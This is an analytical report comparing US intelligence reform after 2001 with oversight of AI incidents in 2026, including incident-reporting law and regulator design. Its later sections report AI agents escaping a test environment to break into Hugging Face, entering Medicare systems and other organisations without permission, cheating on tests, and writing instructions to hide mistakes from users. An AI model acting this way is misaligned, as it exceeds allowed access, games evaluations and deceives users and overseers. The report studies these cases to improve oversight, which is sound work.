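Officials disagreed about whether this repeated the failure of 2001. Dennis Blair, the DNI, said that the agencies had shared the intelligence this time but had not understood it. ASIS International's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010) reports that the former chairmen of the 9/11 Commission also blamed analysis. Chambliss and Burr replied that some of the old faults remained, including weak technology and uncertainty about who was in charge. The committee's list supports both sides. Several reports did not circulate properly, but two agencies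 could have made the connection anyway.

Chambliss and Burr thought Congress had made the NCTC responsible for connecting such reports. The centre told the committee that no body had sole responsibility for this. It concentrated on broad assessments and support for senior officials, and its daily threat report covered only the most serious threats. Nobody there had the job of tracking every lesser threat, so creating a central body had not by itself put anyone in charge of the case.

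Chambliss and Burr valued overlapping work by the CIA and NCTC as a check against mistakes, but wanted one agency to have final responsibility. This makes sense, because each agency may otherwise expect the other to follow up. But giving one agency final responsibility would not have corrected the error the agencies shared. Analysts at the NCTC, the CIA and the NSA were all watching for attacks in Yemen, so another team with the same priorities would have helped little.

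The central watchlists also made it easier to overlook local knowledge. Embassy staff in Abuja suspected that Abdulmutallab was involved with extremists, but officials at CIA headquarters and the NCTC decided there was too little evidence to put him on a watchlist. The people applying the watchlisting standard did not believe they could give extra weight to the embassy's judgement. The State Department could have revoked his visa on its own, but it generally relied on the intelligence agencies to decide who was dangerous. A consular officer searched for the visa but missed it, though a search by passport number or for similar spellings would probably have found it.

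The committee acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight. Officials told it that these reports had been among thousands of others, and that other threats had seemed more urgent. FAS's *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting* reports that a separate panel, which Blair appointed, concluded that the agencies had missed several opportunities to improve their odds of detecting Abdulmutallab. The panel also opposed one of the committee's proposals to widen access to counterterrorism information, so experts who had studied the same failure still disagreed about how much information to pool.

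Camacho and Glicksman's main criticism of the reforms is that policymakers responded to a coordination problem by centralising, without separating the different tasks involved in intelligence. The Christmas Day plot partly supports this criticism, because the new central offices had not produced reliable coordination. But the two senators could reply that the NCTC failed because it had not accepted the central role Congress gave it. One plot is not enough evidence to decide whether the centre needed more authority or only a clearer job.

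### How officials stopped other plots

To find out what works, Dahl compiled a list of 176 plots against American targets that failed between 1987 and October 2010, using press reports, government statements and court records. Fifteen plots failed during the attempt, as Abdulmutallab's did, and the plotters called off nine. For another 24, there was too little reliable evidence to explain the failure. Police, intelligence officers or other outsiders stopped the remaining 128, of which 89 were domestic and 39 overseas.

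| What helped to stop the plot | Domestic plots (89) | Overseas plots (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Intercepted communications | 11 | 6 |
| Chance encounters with police or other officials | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence from overseas | 7 | 22 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Public threats by the plotters | 5 | 0 |

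Informants, undercover agents or tips helped to stop 74 per cent of the domestic plots. If chance encounters and other police work are included, the share is between 74 and 90 per cent, depending on how many plots appear in more than one row. This fits Dahl's view that precise information stops plots, and that analysts seldom stop them by connecting scattered clues. In a later review of Homeland Security, Dahl again found that traditional law enforcement had prevented the vast majority of unsuccessful attacks.

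But a tip may help only if it reaches someone who can use it. In 2006 a shop employee in New Jersey saw a customer's video of men firing what looked like automatic weapons. He called the local police, who sent a copy to state homeland security officials. The video then went to the FBI, which placed two informants in the group and, 15 months later, arrested the men for plotting to attack Fort Dix, an Army base. In his table, Dahl credits informants and tips for such cases, but the investigation also needed local, state and federal agencies to share information.

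Cooperation mattered even more in the case of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. British officials had intercepted emails to an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan who was also writing to Zazi. Their tip helped the FBI find Zazi in Colorado, and agents followed him towards New York. Then New York police intelligence officers questioned an imam about the case without telling the FBI, and the imam warned Zazi. The warning nearly spoiled the investigation and forced agents to arrest him sooner than they wanted.

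*39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11* (Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill, 2011), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, gives most of the credit for foiling the plots to the Bush administration's policies of sharing information and gathering more intelligence. This is compatible with many of Dahl's cases, since he recorded how officials learned of a plot but did not measure how much sharing helped them afterwards. But neither study compares the plots with similar ones under the old system, so neither shows how many the reforms prevented.

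Dahl found 55 failed plots before the September 2001 attacks, about 4 a year, and 121 afterwards, about 13 a year, but his dates allow only a rough comparison. The agencies may have become better at stopping plots, but there may also have been more plots to stop, and the government had more reason to publicise them. Prosecutors may also have counted people who would never have acted. One study found that only about one in five of the people the government identified as international terrorists in the five years after the attacks were convicted.

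Even a well-placed informant may not be enough to prevent an attack. The FBI had one in contact with Mihdhar and Hazmi in San Diego, and the two men still carried out their attack. Dahl's sample consists of failed plots, so it cannot show how often attacks succeed despite an informant.

### Leaks, privacy and the oversight board

Files that more people can open are also easier to steal. Suppose each person with access to a file has a one-in-100,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that the file leaks that year is about 0.1 per cent if 100 people have access, but more than 99 per cent if 500,000 do. In practice, some people are likelier to leak than others, and most never open most files, but the risk still grows with the number of people who have access.

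In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave the website WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables. The State Department had made many of its cables available on a military network as part of the effort to share information more widely. After the leak, it temporarily cut off the network's access to them. The 9/11 Commission had recommended audit trails for shared databases, but these help prevent leaks only if someone notices unusual activity in time.

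Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret documents in 2013. His case is less relevant to sharing between agencies, because he took the files mainly from the NSA's own systems. But it shows that one trusted insider can expose an enormous amount of secret material if a central store lacks good internal controls.

His documents also revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls. Pooling such data can help investigators trace a suspect's contacts, but it also lets officials look into the lives of people who have done nothing wrong. Congress had anticipated this kind of concern in 2004. Brookings' *9/11 and the reinvention of the US intelligence community*, which is broadly favourable to the reforms, notes that the same Act created a Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

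The board was slow to become useful. Congress made it independent of the White House in 2007, but it had no full-time chairman until 2013. In 2014 it reported finding no case in which the telephone records programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and it recommended ending the programme. Congress stopped the bulk collection in 2015. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it with too few to conduct much of its business. A special overseer can investigate what busy committees miss, but this one was vulnerable to having its members removed by the president whose agencies it oversaw.

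### Congress kept its committees

Congress was much less willing to reorganise itself. In 2005 the House made its homeland security committee permanent, and the Senate gave the subject to an existing committee. But other committees kept much of their authority over the Coast Guard, immigration and other parts of the department. By 2011 the department answered to more than 100 committees and subcommittees, up from the 88 that the 9/11 Commission had complained about. The Commission had also proposed giving each house's intelligence committee control over both policy and money, but neither house did so.

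An earlier commission had asked Congress in 2000 to concentrate its oversight of counterterrorism, also without success. Oversight placed a considerable burden on the new department. Tom Ridge, its first secretary, said that he and his top assistants testified 160 times in their first year, and that his staff gave Congress more than 1,300 briefings.

Perrow saw some benefit in divided oversight as well as a fight over territory. A committee that oversees the Coast Guard can publicise a shortage of money or another agency's refusal to cooperate, which the Coast Guard might not dare to do itself. One powerful committee could more easily suppress such complaints. But committees also protect local interests. Small states had enough power in the Senate to preserve a formula that gave Wyoming $61 per person in security grants, California $14 and New York $25. Perrow expected such interests to persist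 in a single committee, so unifying oversight would reduce the department's workload more reliably than it would improve Congress's choices.

### The DNI's office since 2025

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, announced a plan to cut her office's staff by nearly half. MeriTalk's *Clayton Says ODNI Should Act as ‘Board of Directors’ Over Intel Community* reports that the plan folded three centres (foreign influence, weapons and biological threats, and cyber threats) into other parts of the office. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* describes a smaller cut, from 2,000 people to about 1,300. Bill Pulte, a housing finance official with no experience in national security, became acting director in June 2026 and removed more staff. By July the office had little more than half of the roughly 2,000 staff it had when Trump returned to power, according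 to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*.

Many people in both parties agreed that the office had grown too large. Much of its staff was on loan from other agencies, so returning those people to their agencies did not necessarily waste their skills. The cuts mostly spared the NCTC but severely weakened the National Intelligence Council, which brings analysts together to write assessments for the whole intelligence community. Losing the council's experts affects coordination much more directly than losing administrators would.

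Cooperation also suffered from a dispute between Gabbard's office and the CIA. Officials told Reuters that the CIA had stopped writing assessments jointly with the council, according to The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’*. A CIA spokesperson said the agency participated fully in the council's work. Another version of the story, Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, adds an official's claim that the CIA had recently resumed some joint writing. Gabbard's office also briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to members of Congress and their staff, whom her team accused of leaking. These accounts come largely from unnamed officials, but they show a danger of relying on one central office to share information, because its leaders can withhold it.

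Jay Clayton, a lawyer and former federal prosecutor, succeeded Pulte after the Senate confirmed him by 51 votes to 47 on 28 July 2026. *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil* (Lillis, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes an office whose authority had reached a historic low. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, was already acting as the president's main intelligence adviser. Shortly before Clayton's confirmation, Ratcliffe and Pulte had argued over how much of some classified documents to publish, and Pulte gave way.

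Clayton told senators that the office should resemble a company's board of directors, setting priorities and settling disputes while the agencies run operations. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reports that he was later undoing much of his two predecessors' work, and by November he had resumed some briefings to Congress. He was also asking some of the dismissed staff to return (*New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts*, Political Wire, 2026).

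It is too early to know how far he will succeed. Unlike a company's board, which can normally dismiss its chief executive, the DNI cannot dismiss the head of the CIA. The 9/11 Commission warned that a director without a large agency might lack a base of support. Ratcliffe's influence suggests that the president's trust can matter more than legal rank.

### What the absence of another attack shows

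By September 2026 the United States had gone 25 years without another terrorist attack on the scale of 2001. RANE (2007), a risk consultancy, argued that the authorities had disrupted too many plots linked to al-Qaeda's leaders for the group to have simply chosen to stop. But even if al-Qaeda kept trying, it is hard to tell how much the reforms did to stop it.

Attacks of this size are so rare that a long gap may be luck. If they occur at random, the chance of seeing none in 25 years depends on how often they occur on average:

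| Average frequency | Chance of none in 25 years |
|---|---|
| Once in 50 years | 61% |
| Once in 25 years | 37% |
| Once in 10 years | 8% |
| Once in 5 years | 0.7% |

If such attacks would have occurred on average once in 25 years without the reforms, a gap this long is unsurprising. Halving that rate would raise the chance of such a gap from 37 to 61 per cent, so the gap is only about 1.6 times as likely if the reforms halved the rate as it is if they had no effect. Someone who in 2001 expected an attack every five years has much stronger evidence that the danger was lower than they feared, or that something reduced it.

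The reorganisation is only one possible cause. Airlines strengthened their cockpit doors, passengers learned to resist hijackers, and American forces drove al-Qaeda from its bases in Afghanistan. Perrow argued that the government could have improved border and airline security without reorganising anything. Luck helped too, since Abdulmutallab got his bomb past the new agencies and the airport checks.

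The years without another attack on the scale of September 11 are evidence against the claim that the reforms left the country dangerously exposed to frequent attacks of that size. They are weak evidence about the risk of smaller attacks, which continued, and they cannot show whether the DNI, the NCTC or Homeland Security helped prevent larger ones.

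## How far AI oversight resembles intelligence: the incidents of 2026

Intelligence reformers have had few large attacks to learn from, but people who oversee advanced AI had several incidents to study in 2026. Between April and July, AI agents from four frontier developers entered outside computer systems without permission. An AI agent is a model that uses software, and often the internet, to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The known damage was small, but the incidents left a record of who knew what, and when, that can usefully be compared with the record of 2001.

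### Where the comparison holds

Intelligence agencies and AI overseers both look for rare events in scattered and often secret information. After OpenAI announced one of the incidents, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past tests of its models' hacking abilities. It found that six, or about one in 23,500, had led to break-ins at real organisations, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Evidence about a single case may also be split among several parties. The developer has the record of what its model did, the victim has traces of the intrusion, and an outside contractor may have set up the test.

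But only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and governments know who they are. Governments can pass laws requiring these companies to keep records, report incidents and answer questions, an option no government had with al-Qaeda.

Developers also hold most of the evidence about themselves, and they have reasons to delay reporting bad news. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing stock market listings when they announced their incidents, as Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing* notes. An overseer who relies on their reports is in some ways worse placed than an intelligence agency with its own sources.

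The danger can come from a user who misuses a model, a model that acts in ways its developer did not intend, or a company's own mistake, and a single case can involve more than one of these. Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests models' hacking abilities for several developers, set up some of its tests incorrectly. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the models then made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways, according to The Indian Express's *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*

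AI also changes faster than most intelligence targets, so a list of warning signs may be out of date within months. A rise in incident reports is also hard to interpret. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that it may mean AI systems have become more harmful, or only that more people are using them. If reports double while use triples, the rate of reported incidents has fallen by a third. An overseer therefore needs figures on use as well as incidents.

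### Six cases and their dates

In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated environment during one of the company's own tests and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to do better on the test. In June, another OpenAI agent had reached non-public files behind a statistics page of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. The other four cases occurred in tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google.

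The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The Medicare dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places all the events in Irregular's tests in May, but Anadolu Agency reported in July that those involving Anthropic went back to April. A dash marks a date missing from these accounts.

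| Case | Event | Developer learned | Victim learned | Government learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | — | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September (email arrives); 11 September (staff read it) | 15 September (signals agency); 19 September (prime minister's office) | 23 September |
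| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Late July | — | — | 30 July |
| OpenAI, in Irregular's test | May | Late July | — | — | By 7 August |
| Meta | May | Late July | — | — | First week of August |
| Google, three systems | May | Late July | — | — | 18 September |

In the Medicare case, Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the intrusion 93 days after it happened. For the first 55 days, nobody at OpenAI noticed it. For the next 29, OpenAI had a record of the incident but did not tell Australia. Once the Australian government knew, the news took another nine days to reach the institute.

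OpenAI later said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*).

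The Australian delay is more like the failures of 2001. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They took four more days to confirm the weakness and call in the signals agency, and rated the incident "low" in impact. On 19 September an aide to the responsible minister asked whether anyone had contacted the AI Safety Institute. The agency's head of information security replied that nobody had, because his team had focused on verifying and fixing the problem. As with the CIA and the watchlist, telling the other office was not part of anyone's routine, and he was not trying to keep the incident secret.

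### What a reader of all the files could have seen

Suppose an overseer could have read every developer's and contractor's files on 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face.

METR had already reported that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes several incidents that OpenAI discovered on 25 May. In one, a model used an exposed access key without permission while answering a question about earnings in a California county. In another, a model that had been asked for a list of lakes uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. On 9 July OpenAI found that models in training had written themselves instructions to hide mistakes from users. The company published these incidents only on 16 September, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment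 incidents*.

The files also recorded much more serious events that nobody had noticed, including the break-ins during Irregular's tests and the Medicare intrusion. The developers knew about these only in the sense that the information was in their files, just as the CIA knew in March 2000 that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles.

The overseer could have concluded from what people had noticed that models facing a difficult task would sometimes take unauthorised steps, including on the open internet. Even without identifying Hugging Face or Medicare, this strategic warning would have justified some simple precautions, such as checking that test machines really had no internet connection and searching old logs for unexpected outside contacts. The log search would have revealed the break-ins.

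It is easy to exaggerate how obvious this was. OpenAI's later review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and by then the company knew what to look for. In May, an uploaded list of lakes would have looked like a curiosity. An overseer would also have read many reports of odd behaviour that led to nothing, and no account of the summer now includes them.

Still, Anthropic reviewed its tests and published the results nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. It could presumably have run the same search in June, but had no strong reason to. The discoveries of 25 May might not have been alarming enough to prompt a search. A report of any of the April or May break-ins probably would have prompted one, if someone had noticed the break-in at the time.

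### One contractor, four developers

Irregular has confirmed that the cases at all four developers were part of the same issue. Its test machines had live internet access, although the models' instructions described a closed simulation. Constantin argues that one badly configured test is mainly evidence about how developers manage a supplier, whereas four companies separately losing control of their models would be evidence about what models can do. Counting the four cases separately would be similar to the mistake analysts made over Iraq, when they treated many reports from one defector as independent.

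Discounting the incidents because they share a cause can go too far. The open connection explains how the models reached real systems, but not fully what they did there. In four of Anthropic's runs, the model came across evidence that its target was real and carried on. Irregular's configuration error should count once, but the behaviour of models from four developers is closer to four observations. The error also cannot explain the Hugging Face attack, which came from OpenAI's own test environment, or the actions of the Medicare agent, which was doing research.

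When developers share a contractor, one mistake can affect them all at once. Suppose each contractor has an independent 5 per cent chance each year of making a mistake that affects all its clients. If four developers use four different contractors, at least one developer will be affected in about 18.5 per cent of years, but all four in fewer than one year in 100,000. If they share a contractor, all four will be affected in 5 per cent of years and none in the rest. The average number of affected developers is the same. But with a shared contractor, the first developer to notice the mistake can warn the other three, so a prompt report is much more useful.

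That warning came late, and the public learned the whole story even later. Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July. On 7 August it declined to tell a reporter whether companies besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had had the problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Its own report of 14 August gave no total. Google confirmed its case on 18 September, seven weeks after Anthropic.

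Irregular had about 45 employees and depended on developers for its work, so it had good reason to let its clients speak first. A law that required only developers to report would leave contractors free to wait for their clients to speak. Extending the duty to evaluators would cover the one party that could see the common cause from the start.

### Why the law may not have required a report

Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, conclude that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face attack. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three states define in the same way. Three of the four categories in the definition require actual harm, such as bodily injury, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

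The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena find all three conditions debatable in the Hugging Face case, and the third the hardest to meet. If a company's lawyers gave each condition an independent 60 per cent chance of being met, they would put the chance of a duty to report at about 22 per cent.

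The law also makes the duty to report depend on questions that often cannot be answered until after an investigation, such as whether a model was deceptive or what its behaviour implies about future risk. This is backwards, because the purpose of a report is to start an investigation. Even when the duty applies, a developer has to provide little more than the date and a short summary. An official would not learn from these how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to detect the attack, or whether the company had seen similar behaviour before.

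Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, find much the same weakness in the European Union's AI Act, whose definition of a serious incident mostly requires harm to have occurred. A developer may see its model give someone dangerous help but never learn what the person did with it. If the law requires proof of harm, the developer does not have to report the incident, even though it is the only company that saw the danger.

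### Which events to report

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied how nine American industries handle incident reports: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the two aims call for different rules. People report more freely when they do not expect a fine. An industry usually needs more than one system to do both.

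Mandatory reporting mostly covers serious harm, and it can produce a lot of information. By one estimate, manufacturers that are legally required to report submit 90 per cent of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. Mandates may also change behaviour. One study found that consumers made an average of 10.1 per cent fewer complaints about identity theft where companies had to report data breaches to the state attorney general.

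But only a small share of what goes wrong causes serious harm. In a hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. A law that required reports only of major harm would have covered almost none of these incidents, and it would probably cover none of the six cases of 2026.

A wider duty needs clear wording, because companies exploit vague terms. American carmakers withheld documents about safety defects by denying that the problems were defects or related to safety. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach laws, and companies then did not disclose breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. The test "an AI agent entered an outside system without permission" would be much easier to apply than one based on deception or loss of control, and it would cover every case in the table.

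Gomez and colleagues propose that some events should trigger a report whether or not they have caused harm. They base this on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must always report smallpox. For AI, they list help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and loss of control by the developer. They also propose assessing incidents as a group when they share a root cause, as EU financial rules already require. The cases at Irregular's four clients, each fairly small, would then count as one large incident.

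They tried their criteria on ten cases to see which would call for international coordination. Five did, two merited a lower-level alert, and three needed no international response. The last three included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a case in which people had failed to pass on a credible warning. This was a paper exercise by the people who wrote the criteria, so it is better at revealing gaps than at showing that the criteria work.

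One gap concerns harm that has no beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A rule triggered by harm would either raise a permanent alarm or ignore the problem. Banks deal with fraud by setting a tolerable level and reacting when losses rise above it, and Gomez and colleagues suggest treating these harms the same way.

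### Voluntary reports, deadlines and protection

Voluntary systems can collect the near misses that mandatory reporting leaves out. The most admired is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs the system for the FAA and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone.

The US rail regulator copied this design, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would follow aviation's example. AI developers compete fiercely, dislike sharing technical details and have almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary schemes. Dixon and Frase write in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) that voluntary reporting in healthcare has missed incidents and produced data that researchers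 cannot compare. They recommend combining compulsory reports from companies with voluntary ones from staff and the public, all in a standard format.

In September 2026, OpenAI set its own deadlines for disclosing AI safety incidents. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, the company promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but complex cases, particularly those involving third parties, can take longer. Break-ins at other organisations involve third parties, so the firm deadlines may not apply to the cases outsiders most need to know about.

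Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes legally requiring companies to report incidents within 24 hours of discovering them. Had that deadline been in force for the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI would have reported it by about 13 August, four weeks sooner than it did. But his proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would not have applied to the internal agent that entered the portal. The 24 hours also begin at discovery, so the deadline could not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed the intrusion.

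Arnold and Llerena prefer a short initial notice followed by a full report, and think that even an event like the Hugging Face attack might allow a relaxed timetable. That seems reasonable for an authority that wants to learn from the case. A victim whose systems may still be exposed cannot wait as long, which is an argument for setting separate deadlines for notifying victims and authorities.

Protecting those who report also involves a trade-off. In one survey, 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report. Companies that expect a lawsuit may keep fewer records, which leaves investigators with less to read. But a company should not escape responsibility for an intrusion by being the first to describe it. A law could keep the report out of court and still let the victim sue over the intrusion.

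Anonymity is harder to provide for AI companies than for pilots. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, but there are so few frontier developers that almost any useful detail about an unreleased model would identify its owner. Anonymity would do more to protect individual employees, who may fear for their jobs.

### Who receives a report and who hears next

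In American cybersecurity, reports have no common recipient, so companies spend time working out whom to tell and nobody sees all the reports. Wei and Heim cite a count of 22 federal agencies with at least 45 separate reporting requirements, some of them duplicates.

One alternative is the model of the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which gives people one place to report a wide range of incidents and passes each report to the agency responsible. Pollution reports go to the environmental regulator and train accident reports to the rail regulator, so the center does not need to regulate pollution or rail itself. A similar desk in Canberra could have sent OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the signals agency and the AI Safety Institute on the same day.

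A desk like this needs a list of people to inform as well as a list of events. It should tell the victim first. If the fault was in a test, it should then tell the contractor's other clients, followed by other developers that might have the same weakness. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about a company's internal use of its models, even though the federal government would normally handle a threat to national security. A report could therefore stay in a state office, which would repeat the problem of the Phoenix memo.

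Reports may also need to cross borders, as the Medicare case did. The AI Act already allows European authorities to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires its members to have a national reporting system before they join its international one. National offices can then pass on only the incidents others might learn from, which keeps the international system small.

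### Pooling without a central regulator

Reports can be pooled without a central regulator, as they are in aviation. NASA collects the reports but has no authority over airlines. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, also has no regulatory power. Wei and Heim suggest that this lack of power helps, since people trust a recipient that cannot punish them. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that would make their own work look bad. Giving the recipient more power could therefore reduce what it learns.

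The failure of the rail system limits the argument, because most railway companies did not take part even though NASA was no more of a threat to them than to pilots. Someone must have the power to set a common format and make developers report. The 9/11 Commission similarly concluded that only the president could impose shared databases. But a power to demand reports is far narrower than a power to license models or order a company to change them.

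In the 2026 cases, the main need was for information to move faster. A warning to Irregular's clients in April might have prevented the break-ins in May. Services Australia needed a prompt message sent to the right staff. OpenAI identified the agents that had attacked Hugging Face and moved to contain them the same day, so earlier identification would have helped more than an order to stop.

Ortega nevertheless wants one agency to receive the reports, investigate them and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. His proposal would work better than pooling if a developer understood a danger but refused to pay for the remedy, because pooling reports would not solve that problem. But whoever receives the reports could pass them to whichever regulator has the power to act, whether there is one or several.

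Keeping the functions separate has drawbacks. Each transfer can cause delay, as the nine days in Canberra showed within a single government. Companies may also withhold information if they expect the recipient to pass everything to a regulator. The recipient could limit this by forwarding only the few serious incidents on a published list and keeping near misses for learning.

### Overload, leaks and under-reporting

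A system that accepts reports of near misses could receive too many. One estimate from healthcare is that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. At that rate, ten harmful AI incidents a year would mean up to 3,000 near misses, or about 12 each working day. A small office could read that many reports, and NASA's system has averaged more than 40,000 a year. The general public could send far more, and many would be ordinary product complaints.

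The office could also search the files without reading them all. If the form had included a box for the testing contractor's name, a clerk could have linked the four developers' cases without understanding how any of the models worked.

Leaks are a more serious objection, because a collection of reports about weaknesses in developers' and victims' systems would be valuable to criminals, foreign governments and competitors. Developers will also have noticed that OpenAI's email to Services Australia reached journalists, and that almost 100 pages of officials' messages became public soon afterwards. Publication let Australians judge their government, but it may lead the next company to write a vaguer email. The office could restrict the technical details while circulating the facts that others need to protect themselves, much as the 9/11 Commission recommended separating intelligence from its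 source. It would still have to decide when to tell the public.

Under-reporting may be the hardest problem, because a developer cannot report what it has not looked for. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by searching its old records. If the law punishes companies for what they find but not for failing to search, they have an incentive to leave their logs unread. Requiring developers to search after another developer reports a new kind of incident would reduce that incentive. Anthropic ran such a search voluntarily in July.

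Pooling can also help to estimate how many intrusions go unreported, if victims report as well as developers. Suppose developers report 40 intrusions in a year, victims report 30, and 20 appear on both lists. Developers have reported two-thirds of the victims' cases. If they report the same share of all cases, the true total is about 60, of which the two lists together contain 50. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The true total would probably be higher than 60, because the method assumes that the lists are independent, and both sides are more likely to notice a large intrusion than a small one.

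## One national AI regulator or several

A desk that collects incident reports needs little power of its own. A regulator needs more power to test a model for dangerous abilities, audit its developer or order the developer to switch the model off, and governments have to decide how many bodies should hold that power. At the end of 2026, the United States has no AI regulator. The European Union divides the work between a central office and national authorities, and Britain leaves most of it to regulators that existed before modern AI.

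### Who has authority at the end of 2026

On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. A few days earlier he had ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), to lead the task force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that they answer to Trump and his chief of staff.

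The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks" (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification, but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting. The task force is concentrating on using current law (Gold, 2026, *The national intelligence chief steering AI*).

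The charter does propose examining whether the law should require developers to report such events, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that Congress has not authorised the initiative. Without that authorisation, a later president could abolish it as easily as Trump created it. Clayton already coordinates intelligence agencies whose heads he cannot dismiss, and his new role is similar.

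On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a separate Super Intelligence Task Force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will stop the department's investigations from interfering with one another and act as the main contact with Clayton's group. It can ask prosecutors' offices to notify it before bringing charges in AI cases.

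The main federal evaluator of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. It tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot forbid a release. US intelligence agencies have sought a larger role in this testing, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

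In September six AI developers also signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. On 3 December they agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House has considered giving the accord legal force.

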